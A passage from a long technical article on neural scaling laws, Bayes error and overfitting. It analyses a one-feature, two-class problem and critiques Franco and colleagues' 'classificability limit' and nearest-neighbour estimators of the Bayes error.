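2. Networks built from the most common type of unit, the ReLU, compute functions made of straight pieces. Over a distance s, a straight piece departs from a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s².
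3. The divergence from the true probabilities grows as the square of that departure, so it is proportional to s⁴.
4. Substituting N^(−1/d) for s gives a reducible loss proportional to N^(−4/d).

The exponent is thus about 4/d, and the dimension makes an enormous difference to the cost of progress.

| Intrinsic dimension | Exponent | Parameters needed to halve the reducible loss | Parameters needed to cut it a hundredfold |
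|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.2 times as many | 3 times |
| 4 | 1 | 2 times | 100 times |
| 8 | 0.5 | 4 times | 10,000 times |
| 53 | 0.075 | about 10,000 times | about 3 × 10^26 times |

The last row corresponds to the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured for language. On data like this, the power law can continue over any range of network sizes that engineers can afford to train. On one-dimensional data, making the network only a few times larger takes the loss from the start of the power law to almost zero.

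Sharma and Kaplan tested the theory on artificial data from randomly initialised "teacher" networks with between 2 and 19 inputs. They trained "student" networks of many sizes to reproduce the teachers' outputs, with unlimited data. They estimated the intrinsic dimension separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' last hidden layer. Four divided by the measured exponent was almost equal to this dimension. The relation also held for small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

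Language was a weaker test. The measured dimension was above 90, while the exponent implies a dimension of 53. The theory allows this mismatch because 4/d is a lower bound on the exponent, and a network can learn a function with a simple structure faster. For example, when the teacher was the sum of two functions of three inputs each, the exponent matched three dimensions rather than six. But a bound that allows any larger exponent is hard to contradict, and Sharma and Kaplan say that equality would have been more exciting.

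The power-law trends were less clear on the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and SVHN (house numbers). Overfitting is a likely reason, since it ended the scaling with network size on CIFAR-10 and other small image datasets.

The one-feature problem has dimension 1, so the theory gives an exponent of about 4. Ten times as many parameters would then cut the approximation error by a factor of 10,000. The actual reduction may be smaller, because the theory assumes smooth log-odds, and here they go to infinity at both ends of the interval. Beyond a modest model size, the approximation error is so small that adding parameters barely helps.

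### When the dimension matters and when it does not

The dimension affects the exponent only while the network lacks the resolution to represent the data. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes four regimes, according to which resource grows and which is plentiful.

| What grows | Condition | Regime | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | far more examples than parameters | variance-limited | 1 |
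| Network width | far wider than the number of examples | variance-limited | 1 |
| Data | far more parameters than examples | resolution-limited | proportional to 1/d |
| Parameters | practically unlimited data | resolution-limited | proportional to 1/d |

In the resolution-limited regimes, additional examples or parameters divide the data into finer regions, as in Sharma and Kaplan's argument. In the variance-limited regimes, the network is already close to a limit and differs from it only by random variation. When there are far more examples than parameters, the variance of the fitted parameters shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of examples, and the loss approaches its limit at the same rate. Bahri and colleagues trained networks of about 1,000 parameters on much larger datasets and found an exponent close to 1 for every combination of dataset, network design and loss function they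 tested.

That limit is the lowest loss the network can reach at its size, and it may be well above the entropy of the labels. So a small network can have the largest exponent and still end up with the highest loss.

Bahri and colleagues also kept the images in CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, but merged the classes into broader ones. This changed the error but not the exponent for data. Adding random noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10 changed the exponent substantially. So a task with two classes is not necessarily simple. Error may fall about as slowly for sorting photographs into two classes as for sorting the same photographs into 100, but it should fall faster for a problem with one input variable.

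### Discrete skills

Modeling language may require many separate skills rather than fitting a single smooth surface. Continuing a numbered list and closing a bracket, for example, have little in common, and a network might learn one without the other. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues propose that networks learn such skills, which they call *quanta*, starting with those needed most often in the training data.

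Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)). A network that has learned the first n skills still fails on the rest, whose total frequency is proportional to n^(−α). If every skill uses the same number of parameters, the reducible loss falls as N^(−α), where N is the network's parameter count. If every skill takes a fixed number of relevant examples to learn, the loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)), where D is the amount of data, as in Hutter's model.

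Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial task made of 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. In each subtask, the network had to compute the parity of three particular bits (whether the number of ones among them is odd). The average loss fell as a power law, but the loss on any one subtask stayed high until the network or dataset reached a certain size and then dropped abruptly. The average fell smoothly because it combined hundreds of these drops, which happened at different scales.

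The evidence from real language models is less tidy. Michaud and colleagues examined the loss on individual tokens in models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. On some tokens the loss dropped at a single model size, but on most it fell at several. They suggest that most predictions draw on several skills, and concede that what a network learns may not be fundamentally discrete.

On this theory, error on a task that needs only one skill falls in a single step, from guessing to near the Bayes error, rather than as a power law. Such a step on a small task is not evidence against a power law on a large mixture of tasks, because the mixture's curve could be made up of many such steps.

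In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) tries to derive both Michaud's discrete skills and Sharma and Kaplan's smooth surface from one model. The model represents possible inputs as points on a grid and randomly links neighbouring points, where a link means that the same function handles both. *Percolation theory*, the mathematics of such random links, describes the resulting clusters. At a critical density of links, the cluster sizes follow a power law, and each cluster corresponds to one of Michaud's skills. Well above that density, one giant cluster contains most of the data, and the problem becomes the one Sharma and Kaplan analysed.

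For data with six or more dimensions, percolation theory predicts that at the critical density α is 1 and each cluster has an intrinsic dimension of 4. Error should then fall as a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of 1/2. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.095 for language. If the theory holds, language would have to lie above the critical density, where a higher dimension allows a smaller exponent. Brill tested the theory only on toy data from simulated percolation. Under this theory, the one-feature problem is a single cluster of dimension 1, since one function covers every input.

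### A power law without learned features

A model can produce the same power-law curves without learning features, as Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) showed in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*.

Maloney and colleagues start from the *spectrum* of the data's covariance matrix. This is the list of variances along the direction in which the data vary most, then along the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. For CIFAR-10 photographs and Wikipedia text, they found that the i-th variance is roughly proportional to i^(−(1+α)) over a wide range, with no clear cutoff between informative and negligible directions.

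They then generated artificial data with such a spectrum and labelled it with a random linear rule. Their model computed fixed random mixtures of the inputs and learned only a linear combination of those mixtures. Its test loss fell as a power law with exponent α in both the number of features and the number of examples, and levelled off when there were too few of either. When the data varied equally in all directions, there was no scaling law. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model (2026)* extends this analysis to how a power law in the data passes through random nonlinear layers.

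A smooth power law in the loss is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned useful concepts. Data with the right variances but no deeper structure would produce the same curve, and nobody would expect a network trained on such data to gain new abilities. The strong scaling hypothesis therefore depends on natural data having some further property.

The model's power law also ends at a definite point. The artificial data have a finite number of directions, M, and without label noise the loss drops almost to zero once the training set reaches M examples (1,000 in one simulation). Maloney and colleagues infer that language models are still far from this point, because formulas that ignore M fit them well. On a simple problem, M may be so small that the loss drops after a handful of examples, too few to measure a power law.

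### Do the data need a power law at all?

Theorists still disagree about the origin of the power laws. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) supports the view that they come from the data. Its chain of theorems starts with word frequencies, moves to Heaps' law, which says that a text's vocabulary grows as a power of its length, and then to how strongly distant parts of a text depend on each other. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) relates the data-scaling exponent to two statistical properties of real text.

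But the same paper notes that Barkeshli and colleagues found power laws on random walks over graphs, even though the data contain no explicit power law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) adds that many of the proofs concern linear or kernel regression, and that it is unclear how well these represent language modelling.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that generic mechanisms fix the exponents, so that within a broad class of cases, changing the data or design affects only the coefficients. One candidate mechanism involves the softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. When the correct probabilities are close to 0 or 1, training updates shrink as the network approaches them. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) finds that in toy models, this shrinking alone makes the loss fall as a power law with an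 exponent of 1/3.

If that is right, simple data do not guarantee fast learning. On a noise-free task, the log loss could keep falling slowly long after accuracy is perfect. The mechanism should matter little on the one-feature problem, where the correct probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

### Three rates for noise-free problems

*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) uses statistical learning theory to study a simple kind of problem, in which the learner knows a class of candidate rules and one of them labels the data without error (or comes arbitrarily close). It proves that the error can fall on every such distribution at only one of three rates: exponentially, as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, or arbitrarily slowly.

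Error falls exponentially when the learner chooses from a finite list of rules that includes the correct one. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates and every wrong one gets at least 10% of inputs wrong. A wrong rule fits all n examples by luck with probability at most 0.9^n, so the chance that at least one wrong rule fits them all is at most 1,000 × 0.9^n. That bound is 2.7% after 100 examples and less than one in a million after 200.

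When the task is to learn a threshold on a line, error falls as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. If every x above the threshold is an A and every x below it is a B, the examples show only that the threshold lies between the highest B and the lowest A. If x is uniform on 0 to 1, an estimate halfway between those two points is off by about 1/(2n) on average, which gives an error of about 0.5% after 100 examples.

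If the class contains every possible rule, a suitable learner's error still tends to zero, but no rate holds for all distributions. The error on a particular distribution can follow almost any learning curve, including a power law with a small exponent such as 0.1. Hutter's infinite list with arbitrary labels is an example of this case.

These rates assume the best learner for each class. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) examines learners that pick any rule with the fewest training errors, and finds a fourth possible rate, log(n)/n. None of the four rates describes a simple task whose error levels off above zero, but both papers leave out label noise.

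### Noisy labels and near ties

With label noise, the speed of learning depends on how many inputs are almost equally likely to belong to either class. Let p(x) be the probability of class A at x. Predicting the less likely class at x raises the error rate there by |2p(x) − 1|. This increase is close to zero when p(x) is near 1/2, so choosing the less likely class on the hardest inputs adds little error.

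*Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) uses a *margin condition*, which requires the probability that p(x) is within t of 1/2, but not equal to it, to be at most a constant times t^m. With a larger m, fewer inputs have p(x) close to 1/2. In the one-feature problem, p(x) = x, and x falls within t of 0.5 with probability 2t, so m = 1.

Suppose a learner estimates p(x) with a typical error of δ and picks the class it estimates to be more likely. It picks the less likely class mostly where p(x) is within δ of 1/2. Such inputs make up a share of about δ^m, and a wrong pick on one raises the chance of error by at most about 2δ, so the excess error is of order δ^(1+m). A correct model with a fixed number of parameters has a δ of about 1/√n, so its excess error falls as n^(−(1+m)/2). This is 1/n for m = 1 and faster for larger m.

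If p(x) never comes close to 1/2, excess error can fall exponentially. If each of the ten equally common items now carries its usual label only 90% of the time, the Bayes error is 10%. A learner that takes a majority vote for each item has an excess error of about 0.2 percentage points after 100 examples and practically none after 1,000. Its excess log loss falls more slowly, because estimating ten probabilities from n examples adds about 10/(2n) nats, which is 0.05 after 100 examples and 0.005 after 1,000. The same learner on the same data can therefore have an exponential curve for accuracy and a power law for log loss.

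The error rate depends on dimension again when the learner assumes only that p(x) is smooth. Combining Audibert and Tsybakov's result with the standard rate for twice-differentiable functions gives an excess error of order n^(−4/(4+d)) when m = 1. The exponent is 0.8 for one input, 0.29 for ten and 0.07 for fifty. This is similar to Sharma and Kaplan's account, but it comes from a different argument and concerns data instead of parameters.

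### The cost of a misplaced threshold

The one-feature problem allows an exact calculation. Suppose a classifier puts its threshold at 0.5 + e instead of 0.5. It disagrees with the Bayes classifier only for x between those two values, where it answers B although A is likelier. It is wrong there with probability x, and the Bayes classifier with probability 1 − x, so the extra cost at x is 2x − 1. The excess error is

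∫ (2x − 1) dx from 0.5 to 0.5 + e = e².

A threshold at 0.6 raises the error rate from 25% to 26%, and a threshold at 0.52 raises it to only 25.04%.

One small model has two parameters, a and b, and sets the log-odds of class A to a + b·ln(x/(1 − x)). It is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters (here a = 0 and b = 1) gives the true distribution. Under standard large-sample theory, its threshold is off by about 0.61/√n after n examples. Squaring this gives an expected excess error of about 0.375/n. The excess log loss is about 1/n nats, or 1/(2n) for each parameter.

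A cruder learner picks the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set, without using probabilities. Moving the threshold by e from its best position adds about n·e² mistakes on average, but chance changes the count by about √(n·e). The added mistakes outweigh chance only when e exceeds about n^(−1/3), so the learned threshold is typically off by about that much. The excess error is proportional to e² and therefore falls as n^(−2/3), in line with the rate Audibert and Tsybakov give for this kind of learner.

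| Training examples | Error of the two-parameter model | Its log loss (nats) | Error when minimising training mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25.4% | 0.510 | 26.2% |
| 1,000 | 25.04% | 0.501 | 25.3% |
| 10,000 | 25.004% | 0.5001 | 25.06% |

After 100 training examples, the two-parameter model has learned about 95% of the 0.193 nats available. Later progress is practically invisible in the error rate. On a test set of 10,000 examples, chance gives the measured error a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, more than ten times the excess error that remains after 1,000 training examples.

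Label noise makes the threshold harder to find, with an uncertainty in its position of order 1/√n instead of 1/n, but it also means that a small error in that position adds much less classification error. The excess error therefore falls as 1/n with or without label noise.

### Fast learning or a floor?

The two-parameter model learns faster than the scaling laws for natural data would suggest, but a graph of its total error looks like a failure of scaling because almost all of that error is Bayes error. A straight line fitted to the total error on logarithmic axes, from 100 to 10,000 examples, gives an exponent of about 0.003, far below anything in the scaling studies. Subtracting the Bayes error of 25% first gives an exponent of 1, far above most of the exponents in those studies. The ten-item list and a task that depends on a single skill depart from a power law in the same harmless way,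 because there is soon nothing left to learn.

Error sometimes stops falling before it reaches the Bayes error. The nearest-neighbour rule copies noisy labels, so its error stays at 33.3% on the one-feature problem. A model that is too small also stops improving early, sometimes only in log loss. For example, a model that can output only the probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 has the best possible accuracy on the one-feature problem, but only a larger model could bring the log loss down to 0.5 nats.

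On real data, a flat error curve alone is not enough to identify why the error stopped falling. A larger network may do no better because the error is already at the Bayes error, because the network has memorised noisy labels, or because something went wrong in training.

Error can also rise with scale, which neither fast learning nor a floor can explain. In Maloney and colleagues' model, for example, test loss rises sharply when the number of features is close to the number of examples and there is no limit on the size of the fitted weights, even without label noise. Adding the right penalty on large weights removes this peak.

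## What happened when larger networks were given one feature and two classes?

Franco and colleagues report that error also rose with scale on the one-feature problem. They trained two neural networks and two random forests on samples of different sizes and compared their accuracy with the 75% limit. (A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which sorts an example by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about its features.)

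### The experiment

| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Units in each layer | 128, 64, 32 | 1024, 1024, 512, 512, 256, 128 |
| Parameters | about 11,000 | about 2 million |

Franco and colleagues trained both networks with Adam, a standard algorithm that adapts the size of each adjustment. They didn't use *regularisation*, which is any technique that discourages overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights. For each network, they took the highest test accuracy after any *epoch*, or full pass through the training data. They call one of the two forests "constrained" and the other "unconstrained".

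In both pairs, the more flexible model did worse. The simpler models came close to the limit with little data and still did well with a lot. The large network learned the distribution from a fairly small sample, but its accuracy fell as the sample grew. Franco and colleagues conclude that the result "challenges the naïve intuition that bigger is always better". The paper plots the accuracies as curves but doesn't give them in the text.

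The journal *EPJ Data Science* published the study in July 2025. Nobody seems to have published a replication or a reply since.

### Why the unconstrained forest falls short

The forest's result is what one would expect from fitting noise. A tree that can grow without limit keeps dividing the interval until every piece contains training examples of only one class. With a single feature, it then gives a new input the label of the nearest example in its own training sample.

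In a standard random forest, that sample is a random draw with replacement from the training data, and it has about a 63% chance of including any particular example. So about 63% of the trees vote for the label of the new input's nearest neighbour, which is a majority however the others vote, and the forest behaves almost exactly like the nearest-neighbour rule. By this calculation, its accuracy should level off at about 66.7% however much data is added. Limiting tree growth makes each tree average over several noisy labels, which brings the accuracy closer to 75%.

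### Why the large network may have fallen short

The large network can represent any function the small one can, because its extra units can output zero and its extra layers can pass their input on unchanged. So its size does not prevent it from reaching 75%, and the shortfall must come from its training or the data.

Fitted noise is a less convincing explanation here than for the forest, because Franco and colleagues used the test data to pick the best epoch. If the network first learned to switch from B to A near 0.5 and only later memorised noisy labels, its test accuracy would rise to about 75% and then decline, but the published figure would still be the peak. Early overfitting is also unlikely on a large sample, since by the end of the first epoch the network has trained on each example only once.

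If the large network did not come near 75% after any epoch, it probably never learned where to switch classes. That suggests that training was unstable, although this is inferred from the procedure and Franco and colleagues did not test it. The training losses of individual runs would help settle the question.

Accuracy on the one-feature problem is also not very sensitive to errors in the threshold. A threshold that is off by e lowers accuracy by only e², so a network with a single threshold would have to place it at about 0.28 or 0.72 to score as low as 70%. An error that large is unlikely with thousands of examples if training works at all. A network that gives the same answer for every input scores 50%, so if one run in ten ended that way and the rest reached the maximum of 75%, the average would be 72.5%. The paper does not give the number of networks trained at each sample size.

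More data could make the result worse for at least two reasons that have nothing to do with the network's ability to learn the distribution.

One possible explanation is how often accuracy was measured. If it was measured once per epoch and each adjustment used 32 examples, the first measurement came after 4 adjustments with 100 examples and after 3,125 with 100,000. A large network that was accurate for a while and then became unstable would be measured during its accurate period on the small sample, but the first measurement on the large sample could come after that period had ended.

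The other is the size of the test set. If the test set is a fixed share of the sample, a small sample leaves very few test examples. The standard deviation of measured accuracy is almost 10 percentage points with 20 test examples and 0.4 with 10,000. The best of many measurements on a tiny test set can therefore be well above the network's true accuracy, and this bias almost disappears as the sample grows. This bias could account for part of the decline, but it does not explain why the large network did worse than the small one on samples of the same size, because both were measured the same way.

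### Is this a test of scaling?

Two networks are too few for a scaling curve. The large one has almost 190 times as many parameters as the small one and is also twice as deep, so the comparison can't separate the effects of depth and width. It also can't show at what size between the two the problem starts. The paper does not mention tuning the learning rate for each network, and Porian and colleagues found that such tuning changes the conclusions of scaling studies.

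Scaling laws also describe the loss of networks that train successfully. Sharma and Kaplan's theory implies that a network 190 times as large should gain almost nothing on one-dimensional data, so the lack of a gain fits the theory. The theory does not predict the decline in accuracy, but failed training could cause such a decline on any data.

A better test would train networks of many sizes, with several random starts for each size, and choose the learning rate and epoch on separate validation data. It would then measure log loss on a large, fresh test set and subtract the known minimum of 0.5 nats. The problem is small enough that all of this would take little compute.

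The closest comparable experiment supports the result for the small network. In *Classification at the accuracy limit*, Metzner, Schilling and colleagues (2022) generated two overlapping bell-shaped classes with two features and calculated the highest possible accuracy as they moved the classes apart. They used Adam to train a network with 100 hidden units and about 500 parameters on up to 8,000 examples. On a separate test set, the network reached the limit at every distance. So did quite different classifiers, except one that ignores correlations between features, which fell short when the classes were close together. Metzner and colleagues did not try a large network, so their experiment does not show whether the decline would recur.

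A task with only two classes can also have a scaling law. In *Scaling laws in jet classification*, Batson and Kahn (2025) studied a particle physics task in which classifiers distinguish sprays of particles produced by top quarks from more ordinary ones. For each of six classifiers, the log loss fell as a power law in the number of training examples, but the exponents differed. They warn that the best classifier on a small dataset may therefore not be the best on a larger one.

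### What is the classificability limit?

The comparison of networks is only the opening example in Franco and colleagues' paper. Their main proposal is a measure of the highest accuracy that a problem allows, which they call the *classificability limit* (the journal version calls it "classifiability"). Let p(x, a) be the share of class a among examples at x, and let c be the number of classes. They define

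limit = 1 − ((c − 1)/c) · ∫ Σ p(x, a) log(p(x, a)/ρ(x, a)) dx,

where the sum runs over the classes and ρ is a reference function that normalises the integral, which they describe as an entropy. They want the limit to be 1 when the classes do not overlap and 1/c when the classes are completely mixed.

These two conditions don't determine the measure uniquely, because ordinary entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, also satisfies them. On the one-feature problem, the label entropy of 0.5 nats is 72% of its maximum, which would give a limit of 1 − 0.5 × 0.72 = 64%. Simple classifiers reach 75%, so 64% can't be an upper bound.

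Franco and colleagues avoid this by choosing ρ so that the "entropy" at each x is the error rate of the best guess there, which is 1 minus the largest class share. The logarithms then cancel, and the formula reduces to

limit = average over inputs of the largest class share at that input.

The classificability limit is 1 minus the Bayes error, or 75% on the one-feature problem, and calling it an entropy adds little. The paper justifies using entropy by treating maximizing accuracy as equivalent to minimizing cross-entropy. But models with the same accuracy can have very different cross-entropies.

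The class shares are unknown for real data, so the procedure estimates them from neighbouring examples. For each example, it finds the neighbours (either the k nearest or all those within some distance) and records the share of the most common class among them. The average of these shares is the estimated limit.

The estimated limit depends on the size of the neighbourhood. With a single neighbour, the most common class always has a share of 100%, so the estimate is 100% even if the labels are pure noise. If the neighbourhood covers the whole dataset, the estimate is the share of the majority class. Franco and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches these two extremes as the distance shrinks to zero or grows without bound. It converges to the true limit only if each neighbourhood contains many examples but only a tiny fraction of the data.

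The bias can be worked out exactly for the one-feature problem. With unlimited data, all k neighbours have practically the same x, and because x is uniform, the number of As among them is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to k. Averaging the larger share gives these estimates:

| Neighbours | Estimated limit (true value 75%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 83.3% |
| 6 | 78.6% |
| 16 | 76.5% |
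| 32 | 75.8% |
| the whole dataset | 50% |

Franco and colleagues mostly used between 6 and 32 neighbours, so on this problem their estimate would be up to 3.6 points too high.

### Where classifiers beat the estimated limit

The researchers first compared the estimate with trained classifiers on three artificial problems with two features: concentric circles, two interlocking half-moons and four blobs. At each noise level, they trained on 500 points and tested on another 500. They estimated the limit in two ways, from 500 points with 16 neighbours and from 25,000 points with 32. As noise rose, both estimates fell in much the same way as the classifiers' accuracies. The neural network had the same layers as the small one in the first experiment but used regularisation, and the researchers did not use the two-million-parameter network again.

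Franco and colleagues tested the estimate on datasets they generated in the style of Madelon, an artificial benchmark that mixes informative features with redundant and useless ones. Each had 25,000 examples, 32 to 512 features and 4 to 64 classes. With 4 or 8 classes, the estimate followed the accuracy of neural networks apart from a small offset, but the agreement got worse with more classes. The researchers could not tell whether the estimate was wrong or the networks had missed a better strategy. They lean toward the first explanation because weaker and stronger models reached about the same accuracy in runs whose data they did not publish. If those runs are right, using a stronger model did not noticeably reduce accuracy on this data.

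There are good reasons to doubt the estimate. A neighbourhood of 32 examples can't contain one from each of 64 classes. The researchers also compressed the features before estimating the limit, using linear discriminant analysis, which keeps at most one dimension fewer than the number of classes. With 4 classes the neighbours are close together in three dimensions, but with 64 classes there may be up to 63 dimensions, where even the nearest neighbours are far apart.

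On real datasets from fields such as healthcare, ecology and economics, the estimate was usually close to the average accuracy of the best of four standard classifiers. But on several datasets classifiers beat it, and Franco and colleagues examine two of these:

- In Car Evaluation, six categorical attributes completely determine each car's label, so the Bayes error is zero and a tiny decision tree can learn the rule. The estimate was much lower than the classifiers' accuracy because there are few examples for each combination of attributes. The neighbours of a car are therefore often cars with other attributes and other labels.
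- In Digits, a set of small images of handwritten numbers, the estimate was probably too low because the distance between two images does not reflect their meaning. A 1 can be closer to a 7 than to another 1.

No classifier exceeded the true Bayes limit in these cases. That limit is an upper bound on expected accuracy, but the estimate of it can be too high or too low, so a classifier can exceed the estimate.

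Franco and colleagues also trained random forests on growing shares of their four largest datasets, and they describe the trend as similar to that in the one-feature experiment. This experiment used no neural networks, so it does not support their claim about network size. On three of the four datasets, estimating the limit from repeated subsamples brought the estimate closer to the level at which training and test accuracy meet.

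As a rule of thumb, they suggest at least 20 examples for every possible combination of feature values, which is far more data than simple rules need. With 20 yes-or-no features, that is about 21 million examples, even if the label depends on only one feature and a few dozen examples would be enough to find it.

### How well can anyone estimate the Bayes error?

*Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) describes a 1973 method by Fukunaga and Kessell that counts the classes among each example's nearest neighbours. Franco and colleagues use what is in effect the same estimator.

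Renggli and colleagues found a way to compare estimators on real data, where nobody knows the true Bayes error. They give a share r of the examples, chosen at random, a new label drawn uniformly from the c classes. This raises the Bayes error from R to

R + r(1 − 1/c − R).

On the one-feature problem, relabelling 20% of the examples in this way would raise the Bayes error from 25% to 30%. A good estimator should follow this increase as r, the fraction relabelled, grows. They use the best published error rate on each dataset to calculate a range in which the Bayes error must lie at each noise level, and they penalise an estimator when its estimate falls outside that range. An estimator that always stays within the range scores 0, and random guessing scores 1.

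The table compares the 1973 method with one that uses a theorem to convert a nearest-neighbour classifier's test error into a lower bound on the Bayes error. On the one-feature problem, the nearest-neighbour error of 33.3% implies a Bayes error of at least 21.1%. Both methods are scored on their lower bounds on the Bayes error, which correspond to upper bounds on accuracy, and each uses its best settings.

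| Dataset | Class shares among neighbours | Error of a nearest-neighbour classifier |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.42 | 0.29 |

So the older method, which Franco and colleagues in effect reinvented, is the worse of the two for this purpose. Renggli and colleagues also found that every estimator needed the raw inputs to be suitably transformed first, for example by a network trained on other data. This fits the failure on Digits, where the estimate used distances between raw images.

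Even the better method of estimating the Bayes error needs a lot of data. In *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025) tested several estimators on artificial problems with known Bayes errors, running over 2,500 simulations for each set-up. They wanted 95% of an estimator's errors to fall within a range of 5 percentage points. Nearest-neighbour classifiers came closest to this target overall, but they needed at least 1,000 examples per class, and 2,500 per class with only four features. In one test with 20 features and 1,000 examples per class, the classifier's error rate overstated the Bayes error by as much as 10 points, so a trained network could easily beat a supposed limit based on such an estimate.

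Soft labels can be used to estimate the Bayes error without finding neighbours. If the labels are the true class probabilities, the Bayes error is 1 minus the largest probability for each example, averaged over all examples, and the number of features does not matter. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) takes this approach. The approach is limited by the quality of the labels, because only an oracle would know the true probabilities, as *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) points out.

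Averaging a few people's judgments of each item introduces the same bias as using a few neighbours. With three independent labels per item, the estimated limit on the one-feature problem would be 83.3% instead of 75%. Ushio and colleagues describe a newer method that handles soft labels distorted in an unknown way, provided the distortion preserves the items' order from least to most likely to belong to a class.

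## Why can a network with plenty of data still fit the noise?

More data reduces the effect of chance errors in the labels when a classifier averages over many examples, because the errors cancel out. But a network trained until it reproduces every training label may do very little averaging. It then carries some of the noise over to new inputs, and each additional batch of data brings more noise.

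### What copying a noisy label costs

The simplest case is the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example. On the one-feature problem with unlimited data, that label is wrong for the new input with probability 2x(1 − x), which averages 33.3%.

Now let the three nearest examples vote. Class A wins with probability v = 3x²(1 − x) + x³ = 3x² − 2x³. The rule errs with probability v(1 − x) + (1 − v)x, which equals x + v(1 − 2x). The first term averages 1/2 and the second −1/5, so the error rate is 30%. For any odd number k of voters, the same calculation gives

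error = 1/4 + 1/(4(k + 2)),

which approaches the Bayes error of 25% as k grows.

A larger vote also fits the training labels less closely. If each training example is included in the vote on its own label, the rule gets a fraction (k − 1)/(4k) of the training labels wrong.

| Neighbours that vote | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 30.0% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 28.6% |
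| 25 | 24.0% | 25.9% |
| ever more, but a vanishing share of the data | 25.0% | 25.0% |

More data does not help the nearest-neighbour rule because the noisy labels multiply as fast as their influence shrinks. Among n examples, about n/4 carry the less likely label for their x. Suppose each of these changes the rule's answers over a stretch of width w, so that together they affect about nw/4 of the interval. For the nearest-neighbour rule, w is about 1/n, and the affected share stays at a quarter however large n is. (The error rises by only 8.3 points because some of the changed answers turn out to be right.)

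If w shrinks faster than 1/n, the affected share goes to zero. For example, a rule could answer A above 0.5 and B below it, but return the stored label for any input that exactly matches a training example. This rule fits every training label and still has a test error of 25%. Whether interpolation is harmful therefore depends on how far the influence of each noisy label extends.

Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, compared a rule of this kind with other learners that fit all their training labels. The artificial task had one informative feature with eight values, 16 irrelevant yes-or-no features and a Bayes error of 15%. With 4,096 training examples, the excess errors were:

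| Learner | Excess error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Stored labels plus a majority vote for new inputs | 0.1 |
| Random forest | 0.5 |
| Gradient boosting (small trees added one after another) | 6.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 12.5 |
| One fully grown decision tree | 13.1 |

Nikolaou proves that every interpolating learner stores the same amount of label noise per training example, equal to the entropy of the label given the input. Learners differ only in how much of that noise affects their predictions on new inputs.

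The forest did far better here than an unconstrained forest should do on the one-feature problem, where it behaves almost exactly like the nearest-neighbour rule. The irrelevant features probably explain the difference, because they let each tree split the data differently. Each tree's vote on a new input then depends on different training examples, so the combined vote averages over many labels.

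### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by what happens to their expected test error as the training set grows without limit:

- In *benign* overfitting, the error approaches the Bayes error.
- In *tempered* overfitting, it settles somewhere between the Bayes error and the error of random guessing.
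- In *catastrophic* overfitting, it ends up no better than random guessing. For regression, where the output is a number, the error grows without bound.

The nearest-neighbour rule is tempered, and so were the networks that Mallinar and colleagues trained to fit every label. In one experiment, they flipped a chosen share of the training labels in a two-class version of CIFAR-10 (animals against vehicles), trained a large image network on the result and measured its error on correct test labels. As the training set grew, the error settled at roughly the share of flipped labels instead of falling to zero.

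If 20% of the labels are flipped, such a network misclassifies about 20% of correctly labelled test examples. On test labels with the same noise, its error rate is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, while the best possible rate is 20%. The nearest-neighbour rule has exactly this 32% error rate when every label has the same chance of being flipped.

The same thing happened when every input had the same true label, so the image task was not the cause. Mallinar and colleagues trained a three-layer network on random inputs with ten coordinates. Even with a large sample, a network that fitted the flipped labels still predicted the wrong label for some inputs.

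*Kernel regression*, which predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, can partly explain why a network with plenty of data still fits the noise. Very wide networks behave like kernel regression under certain training conditions. The test error depends on the kernel's eigenvalues, which measure how readily the method fits progressively finer patterns. If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−α) and the label noise has variance σ², the squared test error of an interpolating fit, one that matches every training label exactly, tends to ασ² as the training set grows, while the lowest possible error is σ².

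For the Laplace kernel, α is 1 + 1/d, where d is the dimension of the data, so the excess error is σ²/d. That is 10% of the noise variance in 10 dimensions and 1% in 100. With the smoother Gaussian kernel, whose eigenvalues fall faster than any power law, interpolation is catastrophic. These formulas rest on approximations from statistical physics, but simulations agreed with them.

### Networks with one input

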